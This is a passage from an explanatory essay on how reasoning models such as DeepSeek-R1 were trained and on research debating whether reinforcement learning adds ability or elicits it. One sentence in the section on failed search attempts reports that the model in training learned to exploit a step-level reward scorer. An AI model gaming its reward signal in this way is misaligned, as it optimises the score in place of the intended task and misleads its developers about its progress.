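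Training R1-Zero took 512 Nvidia H800 chips about 198 hours, which DeepSeek priced at $202,000. This excludes the cost of the base model.

### What DeepSeek added to make R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between Chinese and English. DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages to fix this:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on several thousand long chains of thought. It had taken correct answers from R1-Zero, and people and another model had rewritten them in a more natural style.
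2. It ran GRPO again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language. This reward made the model's performance slightly worse.
3. It sampled many answers from the resulting model and kept the correct ones, much as STaR does. It combined about 600,000 of these with 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the original base model on the whole set.
4. It ran reinforcement learning once more, using rules for reasoning problems and learned scorers for helpfulness and harmlessness.

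The table compares the results with those of DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model that DeepSeek built from the same base model.

| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 43.2% | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
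| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests), win rate | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The extra stages made R1 much better at programming and at ordinary requests. They added little to its AIME score, and R1 did worse than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. So the mathematical ability didn't depend on the human-edited examples, though much of what made R1 pleasant to use depended on them.

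Those examples also shaped R1's writing style. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, while R1 more often writes "I", because DeepSeek thought users would find this more engaging. DeepSeek warned that the style could make people trust the model too much, and said the style mostly reflected its own design choices.

### Distillation

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples from the third stage to fine-tune smaller models, a process called distillation. These models learned to predict the next token of R1's text, as a base model learns to predict human text, with no reinforcement learning of their own.

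A distilled model with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, three times GPT-4o's 9.3%. DeepSeek also compared distillation directly with reinforcement learning, using Qwen2.5-32B, an openly available base model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A copy trained by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps scored 47.0% on the same test, while a distilled copy scored 72.6%.

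DeepSeek did not use equal computation to train the two copies, and the distilled one benefited from all the computation that had gone into a teacher about twenty times its size. Still, the result makes it harder to define reasoning models by their training signal, because the distilled copy writes long chains of thought and solves hard problems but was trained purely by imitation. In this case, reinforcement learning was needed to produce the text, and another model could then learn the ability by training on it.

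Applying reinforcement learning directly to small models was less reliable. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that early attempts with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters failed, and that the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. But a different 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2-Math, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. Qwen2-Math had more mathematical training to begin with, which suggests that prior training matters as well as size.

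### The failed attempts at search

DeepSeek also tried two methods that many people suspected OpenAI of using for o1. One was a step-level reward model, a network that scores each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek had trouble defining a step in general reasoning and deciding whether each step was correct. Labels from other models weren't good enough, and human labels would have been too expensive at scale. The model in training also learned to exploit the scorer. The scorer helped choose among finished answers, but DeepSeek decided that its benefit during training didn't justify the computation.

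The other was Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind AlphaZero. DeepSeek had the model divide its answers into marked steps so that a search program could explore different continuations. A value model estimated which partial answers were promising. DeepSeek then trained both models on the solutions the search found, hoping that each round would improve the next.

A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, whereas a language model chooses among roughly a hundred thousand tokens at each step. The number of possible continuations therefore grows far faster. DeepSeek limited how many continuations the program could explore from each point, but the search tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train, and since it guided every step, its errors made the whole search worse. Essentially the same problem had counted against PPO's second network,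 since it is hard to tell from half a chain of thought whether the answer will be right.

As DeepSeek acknowledged, these failures don't rule out tree search for language models. Its search could improve answers when it had a value model trained in advance, but DeepSeek couldn't get the repeated improvement that had made AlphaZero so strong. Other researchers have kept trying, for example in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026).

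R1-Zero is better evidence than the failures. It roughly matched o1, although DeepSeek's training program only sampled complete answers and scored them, without comparing partial solutions or keeping a search tree. The only search outside the chains of thought was therefore exploration during training. When R1 answers a user, it runs like any other language model. So at least one model of o1's standard works without a hidden explicit search, contrary to the claim that reasoning models must use one.

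Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, independently reached a similar conclusion. In the same month, it described its model Kimi k1.5 and reported a score of 77.5% on AIME 2024. Moonshot also trained its model without tree search, step-level rewards or a value model, though it used a different algorithm from GRPO and first fine-tuned the model on a small set of long worked solutions. It thought a value model could even hurt training, because it would penalize a mistake as soon as it appeared, even though solutions that make a mistake and then correct it are useful for teaching a model to recover from errors.

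### What the base model could already do

The "aha moment" soon looked less mysterious. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was trained from, on 500 MATH problems and found that its answers already contained self-reflection. In one answer about Pascal's triangle, the model wrote that it was overthinking and should try again. Most of the other base models they tested also produced self-reflection.

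This fits DeepSeek's observation that such words were rare early in training. Liu and colleagues collected up to 40,000 answers from each model, enough to find uncommon behaviour, and reinforcement learning needs only an occasional success. Training seems to have made an existing behaviour more frequent and may not have created it, although the phrase "aha moment" implies that it did.

The habit probably came from the pretraining text. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes this text as ordinary web pages and e-books, with a lot of mathematics and code. But some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. The Qwen2-Math experiment partly addresses this concern, because Alibaba released that model in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1, and reinforcement learning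 still improved it.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether self-correction helped. They took problems on which R1-Zero sometimes reconsidered its work, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers that included reconsideration with that of answers that didn't. On nearly half of the problems, the answers with reconsideration were no more accurate. This comparison may understate the benefit of reconsidering, because a model may be more likely to reconsider when it has already made a mistake. A better test would interrupt answers partway, continue each one both with and without a chance to reconsider, and compare the accuracy of the results.

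The answers also grew longer at least partly because of how the training algorithm handles length. In the version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues analysed, the program divides each answer's effect by its length. In the example with eight answers, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. If it is 100 tokens long, each token gets a push of −0.0058, but if it is 1,000 tokens long, each gets only −0.00058. Long wrong answers are therefore penalised less per token, and the model drifts towards them. Among correct answers, the pressure favours short ones, because they get a larger push per token.

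Liu and colleagues removed this division by length, along with the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. With the corrected method, answers still grew while the model was improving, but they grew less once improvement slowed. Wrong answers became much shorter, and accuracy stayed about the same. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), which tested the separate effects of right and wrong answers, found the same pattern of results with and without the correction. So the bias seems to affect length more than learning. The formula DeepSeek printed for R1 doesn't include the division by length, so it is unclear how much of the growth in R1-Zero's answers came from this bias.

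Comparisons of models before and after training can also mislead. Many attempts to reproduce R1-Zero used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Liu and colleagues found that the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics version averaged 33.1% on five tests when given only the question, but 7.9% when given DeepSeek's prompt. Reinforcement learning could raise the average to about 40% from either starting point. The gain was about 7 points with the question alone and about 32 with DeepSeek's prompt, but most of the larger gain came from undoing the prompt's damage.

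Pretraining mattered a great deal in their experiments. Reinforcement learning raised the score of a small Meta Llama model only from 3.3% to 6.8%. After the model had further pretraining on mathematical text and worked solutions, the same method brought its score to 20.7%.

The strongest case for elicitation came from *s1*, a study by Muennighoff and colleagues that appeared shortly after R1. They fine-tuned an instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-32B on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by one of Google's reasoning models. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50%. When a program added the word "Wait" each time the model would have stopped, the score rose to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30.

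A thousand worked examples can't teach a model much new mathematics, so s1 suggests that the model already had most of the knowledge and needed to learn how to use it. But the examples came from a model that Google had already trained to reason, so s1 is a small case of distillation. It doesn't show that a model could learn to reason this way without reinforcement learning at some stage. The number of examples also mattered, since a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples reached 72.6%.

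The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez) used s1 and R1-Zero to argue in early 2025 that "Reasoning models are just LLMs". He was annoyed that some critics of language models had begun to call o1 and R1 something else, which spared them from admitting a mistake. He pointed out that R1 is the same kind of next-token model they had criticised, with no explicit symbolic reasoning.

He is right about R1's architecture and how it produces text. His further claim, that pretraining already gave these models what they needed to reason, fits Liu and colleagues' results but goes beyond them. Finding self-correction in a base model doesn't show that the model could have solved the problems R1-Zero solves, which is the question the later pass@k studies address. Not all the critics were wrong, either, since R1-Zero is close to what Razied predicted in 2023 for a model that trains on its own mistakes.

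### Open and closed models

Because R1's weights are public, anyone can run it and confirm that a single network writes the whole answer, one token at a time. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper for Nature, said that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand". He also thought it was too early to draw conclusions about what happens inside the model. We can know that R1 has no outside search program without knowing what makes it abandon an approach, or whether its written reasoning reflects the computation that produces the answer.

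DeepSeek did not publish the training data with the paper. OpenAI's researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told the Nature referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025). Copying o1's reasoning directly would have been difficult because OpenAI hid it.

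R1 makes the simple account of o1 much more believable, but it can't show how OpenAI trained o1, which is a closed model. OpenAI may have made step-level scorers work where DeepSeek couldn't, or it may have trained o1 on written examples of backtracking, as Lambert suspected. Either way, the finished model could look much the same to a user.

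## Does the training add ability or bring out what was there?

To test whether a base model could already solve the problems that its RLVR-trained version solves, researchers can give it many attempts at each one. In April 2025, a Tsinghua University team tried this with a range of smaller models and found that, given enough attempts, the base models solved more problems than the RLVR-trained versions. The team concluded that RLVR is elicitation, meaning it makes a model reliable at things it could already do. Others have disputed this since, partly because they get different results and partly because it isn't clear what "could already do" means.

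### Counting attempts

The measure in most of these experiments is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* independent attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The score for a whole test is the average over its problems. Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers generate *n* answers to each problem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

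pass@k ≈ 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs include the correct one, so the estimated pass@2 is 50%. This estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated experiments. Putting *c*/*n* into the simpler formula gives 44% here, and that method's estimates are too low on average.

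Which of two models scores higher can change as *k* grows. Suppose a test has two problems, A and B. The base model solves A 90% of the time and B 2% of the time, while the trained model always solves A and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 50% |
| 2 | 51.5% | 50% |
| 10 | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is better for someone who asks once, but the base model is better for someone who can make 100 attempts and recognise the right answer. A crossing like this shows that training made some problems harder for the model, but it doesn't rule out that training also let the model solve new ones. If the test also had a second problem like B, and a problem C that only the trained model could solve, the base model would still go from 23.5% with one attempt to 68% with 100, while the trained model stayed at 50%.

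### The Tsinghua experiments

For mathematics, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with versions of them that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The models got up to 128 attempts per problem on some tests and up to 1,024 on harder ones such as AIME 2024. The study also covered programming and visual problems, but the starting models for those had already had some instruction tuning or distillation.

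The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then pulled ahead. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, many from physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts (*k* = 128).

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training, so that they could follow one model over time. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

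| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The gain on single attempts is much larger than the loss at *k* = 256, and most of the loss on new problems came late, when the single-attempt score had nearly stopped rising. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps of training went through the same 2,000 problems about 29 times. On 500 problems from the MATH dataset, however, all six training algorithms that the group compared ended slightly above the base model at *k* = 256, with 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%.

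The lists of solved problems are more informative than the averages. On AIME 2024, the Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues then asked whether the trained model's solutions were texts that the base model was likely to write. They measured this by perplexity. For a text of *T* tokens, to which the base model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on,

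perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ log *p*ₜ)

A low value means that the base model gives the text a high probability. The trained model's answers had values about as low as those of the answers the base model was most likely to write. The group took this to mean that the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning.

This is weaker evidence than the lists. It covers only two problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so a few very unlikely ones can barely affect it. If five tokens in a 1,000-token text drop in probability from 1/2 to 1/1,000, the perplexity rises by only 3%, but the whole text becomes about 30 trillion times less likely. A solution can therefore have an ordinary perplexity even if it depends on a few choices that the base model would almost never make.

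With distillation, by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored higher than its base model at every *k*. Yue and colleagues concluded that a model can learn new patterns of reasoning from a stronger teacher, whereas RLVR works only with what the model writes itself. They noted that Go programs can start from nothing and keep improving, but a language model that strays far from its pretraining mostly produces nonsense and earns no reward. They left open whether much more training, or training in which a model acts and gets feedback over many turns, would remove the limit on RLVR.

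### Rewards by coin toss

Another result made some of the gains look even less like learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by GRPO and varied what earned the reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on the 500 MATH problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The answer the untrained model gave most often | 27.1 |
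| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Rewards decided by coin toss contain no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from them. Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Nothing ran the code, so the model wrote the output itself, often quite accurately. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. After training with random rewards, about 95% of answers contained code.

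The researchers could also produce the same habit without training. When they made the model open with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. So strengthening a model's existing habits helps only if those habits are good, which may be why random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse.

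It is less obvious how random rewards can strengthen a habit. GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, so random pushes up and down should cancel out. Shao and colleagues attributed the effect to clipping. With a 20% limit on increases, a token with probability 0.1 gets no further push upward once it reaches 0.12. A token with probability 0.9 never reaches its limit, because that would be 1.08. Over many updates, common choices therefore gain at the expense of rare ones. When the researchers turned clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, though individual runs still improved or worsened by chance.

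Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, proposed a simpler explanation, that the test problems were in Qwen's training data. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B only the first 60% of each MATH problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a test released after the Qwen models, Qwen's completion rate was zero.

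Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic problems that couldn't have been on the internet. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen on these problems, beyond what they took to be the base model's limit. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

Memorised tests can't be the full explanation, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated word problems to study OLMo-2, whose developers have published copies from many points in its training. It compared a copy from the end of ordinary pretraining with one from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun to add more carefully chosen and task-focused text. Both copies were then trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. The later copy's best run rose from 13.5% to 80%, while the earlier copy never got above 14%.

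The 80% should be read with caution because it is the best of 16 runs, and picking the best run requires knowing the right answers. The later copy's average gain was 4.5 points on one set of answers and 13.7 on the other. Still, neither clipping nor leaked tests alone easily explains the difference between the copies. Mao and colleagues suggest that a model can have abilities that its score doesn't show and that almost any training may bring out. In the same study, two copies that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards.

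Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's output is, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and settings.

Correct rewards may do more than strengthen existing habits. The OLMo models that Shao and colleagues trained improved substantially only with correct rewards. On AIME 2025, which came out after the Qwen models, correct rewards did clearly better than the others. With correct rewards, Qwen's use of code also rose at first, but then fell as the model got better at solving problems in words, which looks more like learning. Still, a large gain by a Qwen model on a test that came out before the model is poor evidence that a training method teaches reasoning.

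### Similar gains without training

If RLVR only makes a model favour what it already finds likely, the same effect should be possible with the base model and no training. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They raised the base model's probability for each whole answer to a power, usually 4, and sampled from the result. With a power of 4, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

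The simple way to make a model favour likely text is to lower the temperature, but this sharpens the choice of each token separately rather than the choice among whole answers. Suppose a solution can begin with step *a*, which leads to one answer with probability 0.44, or step *b*, which leads to two answers with probability 0.28 each. Squaring the probabilities of the first steps compares 0.44² with 0.56², which makes *b* more likely. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers compares 0.44² = 0.194 with 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157, which favours *a*, the step that leads to the single most likely answer. Karan and Du think sharpening whole answers helps with reasoning because it steers the model away from steps that look promising but lead only to continuations that are each unlikely.

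No program can list every possible answer, so they used a standard approximation:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program keeps the new version or the old one by a weighted random choice that favours the version the base model finds more likely.
4. After ten such rewrites, the model writes the next block.

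This is explicit search, although the scorer is just the base model's own probability. It never checks whether an answer is right.

| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH (500 problems) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics, which the GRPO model was trained on, and beat it on programming. Its answers also stayed varied, so its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every *k* above 1. It generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, though *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster.

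Lowering the temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH, so much of the base model's low score came from sampling at too high a temperature. The trained model was also a weak stand-in for R1. Its answers averaged 671 tokens, compared with 600 for the base model, so it hadn't learned to reason at length.

Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 10% to 19.3%. Power sampling did no better than always choosing the most likely token, and it left more answers unfinished or stuck in repetition. Both methods had a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, so power sampling might do better with a higher limit.

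Zhang and colleagues then combined the two models. They generated answers with the base model but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed. Replacing only about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% alone. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut the score from 10% to 4.5%.

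Counting tokens seems to me a misleading way to argue that RLVR only elicits existing ability. The base model wrote 96% of these solutions, but each borrowed token changes everything it writes afterwards. The answers nearly doubled in length, to about 6,200 tokens, so the other 4% still comes to some 250 tokens per answer. In a sample of successful answers, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and no simple rule the researchers tried reproduced their effect. The base model could carry out most of each solution but was bad at making certain choices along the way.

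### Lucky guesses

All of this treats a correct final answer as a sign that the model solved the problem. That is doubtful when the model gets hundreds of attempts, because it may have guessed the answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Models guess better than that because they can rule out most numbers.

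Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on 17,000 mathematics problems to reproduce R1-Zero. There were too many answers to check by hand, so they had a small DeepSeek model check each chain of thought several times.

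The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found, but on the stricter measure the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger for 2025, whose problems the base model can't have seen. It was much smaller on easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attributed this to Minerva's many physics questions, which were unlike anything in the trained model's training.

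Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the base model's solutions themselves. They chose the hardest AIME 2024 problems that the 7-billion-parameter model had solved, after removing ones that were easy to guess. Of the six problems they could judge, five had at least one sound solution. So the base model's successes weren't all luck, but six problems are too few to show how much of the average was luck. The automatic checker might also wrongly reject a base model's solutions because the writing is untidy, although Wen and colleagues inspected cases that it rejected and agreed with the rejections.

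They also explained why rewarding correct final answers should favour good reasoning, even though it sometimes rewards bad reasoning too. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right answer, 1/4, but the same trick fails on most other fractions. If sound methods reach the right answer more often than unsound ones, they earn above-average rewards over many problems, and training makes them more common.

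Programming offers a cleaner comparison because it is very hard for a program to pass a set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron, a 7-billion-parameter model, stayed ahead of its starting model at up to 1,024 attempts on most versions of a programming benchmark. The starting model had already been distilled from R1, so this isn't a comparison with a base model. But Yue and colleagues had also tested a distilled model with further training in programming and found the opposite, so the quality of the training seems to matter a lot.

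### Longer training and problems that were out of reach

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), short for prolonged reinforcement learning, argued that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. The ProRL team suspected that other groups had trained on a single subject, and for too few steps for real exploration to begin. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), the team held that longer training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its starting model. Wen and colleagues describe the result as more mixed, with new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k.

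More training steps alone aren't enough, since pass@256 kept falling in Yue and colleagues' own run. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) helps reconcile these results by tracking individual problems. During training, the model became able to solve a fair number of problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, both on new tests and on problems like those in the training set. It also lost the ability to solve others that it used to solve occasionally, and these losses cancelled out more and more of the gains as training went on. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight of eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

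A flat or falling pass@256 can hide real gains. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that current training uses a single reward for three jobs: keeping rare solutions, making common ones reliable, and finding new ones. Ordinary RLVR is mainly good at making common solutions reliable.

Finding new ways to solve problems is harder. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that if the model never solves a problem, the training has nothing to reinforce. The model has to learn from other problems first, as Polu's theorem prover did with its inequalities.

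### Building on simpler skills

Yuan and colleagues argued in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. For example, a model may be able to reverse a word and to replace each letter with the next one in the alphabet, but fail when it has to do one and then the other. On their account, a model that learns to combine such operations has gained a new skill, even though it already knew each part.

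*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler mechanism, in which the model gets better at individual steps and doesn't need to learn anything about combining them. By LeCun's formula for compounding errors, a model that gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If training raises the success rate at each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or 16.8%. The success rate rises a little more than twofold at each step and about 70-fold on the whole problem.

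To test this, they invented four small rule systems that were unlikely to appear in pretraining data. In one of them, the letters *a* to *g* stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, and the model has to add moves along a line. "Forward *ad*" is 3 steps forward and "back *ef*" is 33 steps back, so their sum is 30 steps back, written "back *ec*". The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on single operations only, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

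The researchers classed a problem as impossible for a model if it failed all 128 attempts, and as possible if it succeeded in at least one attempt in eight. Training moved 22.6% of the impossible problems into the possible group, and the models then solved those problems 60% of the time on average. The success rate on longer chains of steps closely followed the product of the success rates on the separate steps. Some Llama and Gemma models also got worse at single operations they had mastered.

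I find this convincing as an explanation of how training on easy problems can unlock hard ones. Whether the unlocked problems show a new ability is harder to say. Here is the five-step example again, with different numbers of attempts:

| Attempts | Chance of solving it before training | Chance after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24% | 17% |
| 8 | 2% | 77% |
| 128 | 27% | nearly 100% |
| 1,024 | 92% | nearly 100% |

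The untrained model would usually fail all of 128 attempts, and Wang and colleagues would say that it lacked the ability. But it would almost certainly succeed at least once in the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed on AIME, so they would describe the same change by saying that training had added nothing.

### What would count as a new ability?

A language model gives every token some probability, so it gives some probability to a correct solution to any problem that has one. If "the base model could already do it" means only that this probability isn't zero, then the base model could already solve every solvable problem, and no training could ever add an ability. AlphaZero started as a random network that gave some probability to every legal move. All the games it later won were possible from the beginning, but nobody would say that the random network already knew how to play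 chess.

(Strictly, this is true of the network and not always of the program that samples from it. Yue and colleagues used a common setting that leaves out the least likely tokens at each step, up to about 5% of the total probability. With that setting, some solutions really are impossible for the base model, though a different setting would make them possible again.)

Yue and colleagues acknowledged this problem, noting that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Their argument relied on the base models needing only 128 or 1,024 attempts. That is reasonable, but it makes their claim one about how often a model succeeds. Going from one success in 1,000 attempts to nine in ten is a large change, whether or not we call it a new ability. The change matters most where there is no answer key, because someone who can't tell which of 1,000 answers is right can't use the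 base model's one correct answer.

Researchers can test whether training adds ability if they set the threshold success rates in advance. They might count an ability as added if the base model succeeds less than once in 10,000 attempts and the trained model at least once in eight. The problems should be new, the answers hard to guess, and the results reported for each problem as well as on average. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failures in a row. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that is 300 million tokens per problem, about five times what o3 used on each ARC puzzle in its most expensive run. This is feasible for a few dozen problems but not for a large test.

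The threshold of 10,000 is arbitrary, and the amount of compute used in training might be a more natural one. If sampling from the base model can find the solutions with less compute than that, training has mostly made them easier to get. If sampling would take far more, it makes little practical difference that the base model already gave them some probability.

No experiment described here used a threshold that strict. Experiments that allowed 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem gave mixed results. Most of the improvement on a single attempt comes from problems that the base model could already solve occasionally. Some problems do go from no successes in hundreds of attempts to frequent success, and others go the opposite way.

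### From small models to large ones

Almost all of this evidence comes from small models and short training. Wen and colleagues note that most studies have stayed at or below 32 billion parameters because of the cost, while R1-Zero's base model has 671 billion. Wang and colleagues trained for 100 steps, and Yue and colleagues trained for 450 in their own run, but R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000. Many of the experiments also used Qwen models and tests that those models had partly memorised.

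It isn't clear whether these differences make training more or less likely to add ability. A larger base model solves more problems by chance, which gives reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce, but it is also more likely to be capable of the same solutions already, given enough attempts. Longer training gives a model more time to build one skill on another, but also to lose rare solutions. Anyone with enough computing power could compare R1-Zero with its base model at large *k*, but outsiders can't do the same for OpenAI's closed models.

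The small-model results show that a higher score after RLVR doesn't by itself prove that a model has gained a new ability, but they don't establish a limit on the method. Yue and colleagues described what "current" RLVR did in early 2025, and they suggested that larger-scale training might go further.

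## Apple's puzzle experiments and the replies, from June 2025

Most of the pass@k studies used competition mathematics problems, which models may have seen before and which researchers can't make harder by a fixed amount. In June 2025, six researchers at Apple tried to avoid both problems by testing commercial reasoning models on puzzles that can be made any size. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that every model failed completely once the puzzles were large enough. Critics of language models took this as proof that little had changed since o1, while defenders attributed the failures to the test.

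### The puzzles and the results

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks to another of three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^*n* − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | 11 for three pairs |
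| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern | Roughly in proportion to the number of blocks |

A program checked every move, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The researchers compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode to the same model with that mode off, and DeepSeek-R1 to the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. They collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens per answer. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, but could not read its chains of thought.

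On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Claude's reasoning mode often found the right solution early and then went on to try wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better even when the non-reasoning models got enough extra attempts to use as many tokens in total, so the advantage can't have come only from writing more. On large puzzles, both kinds scored zero.

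Two other results attracted a lot of attention. The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but the chains got shorter again near the size at which the models began to fail, even though most were well below the length limit. The drop was most obvious in o3-mini. The models also still failed at about the same sizes when the researchers put a solution procedure in the prompt for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping. The researchers had expected following a procedure to take much less work than finding one.

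This last finding is more convincing for Tower of Hanoi, where the procedure dictates every move. The procedure for Checker Jumping is a search that tries each legal move and backs out of dead ends, so a model that follows it still has to explore a lot.

### The arithmetic of Tower of Hanoi

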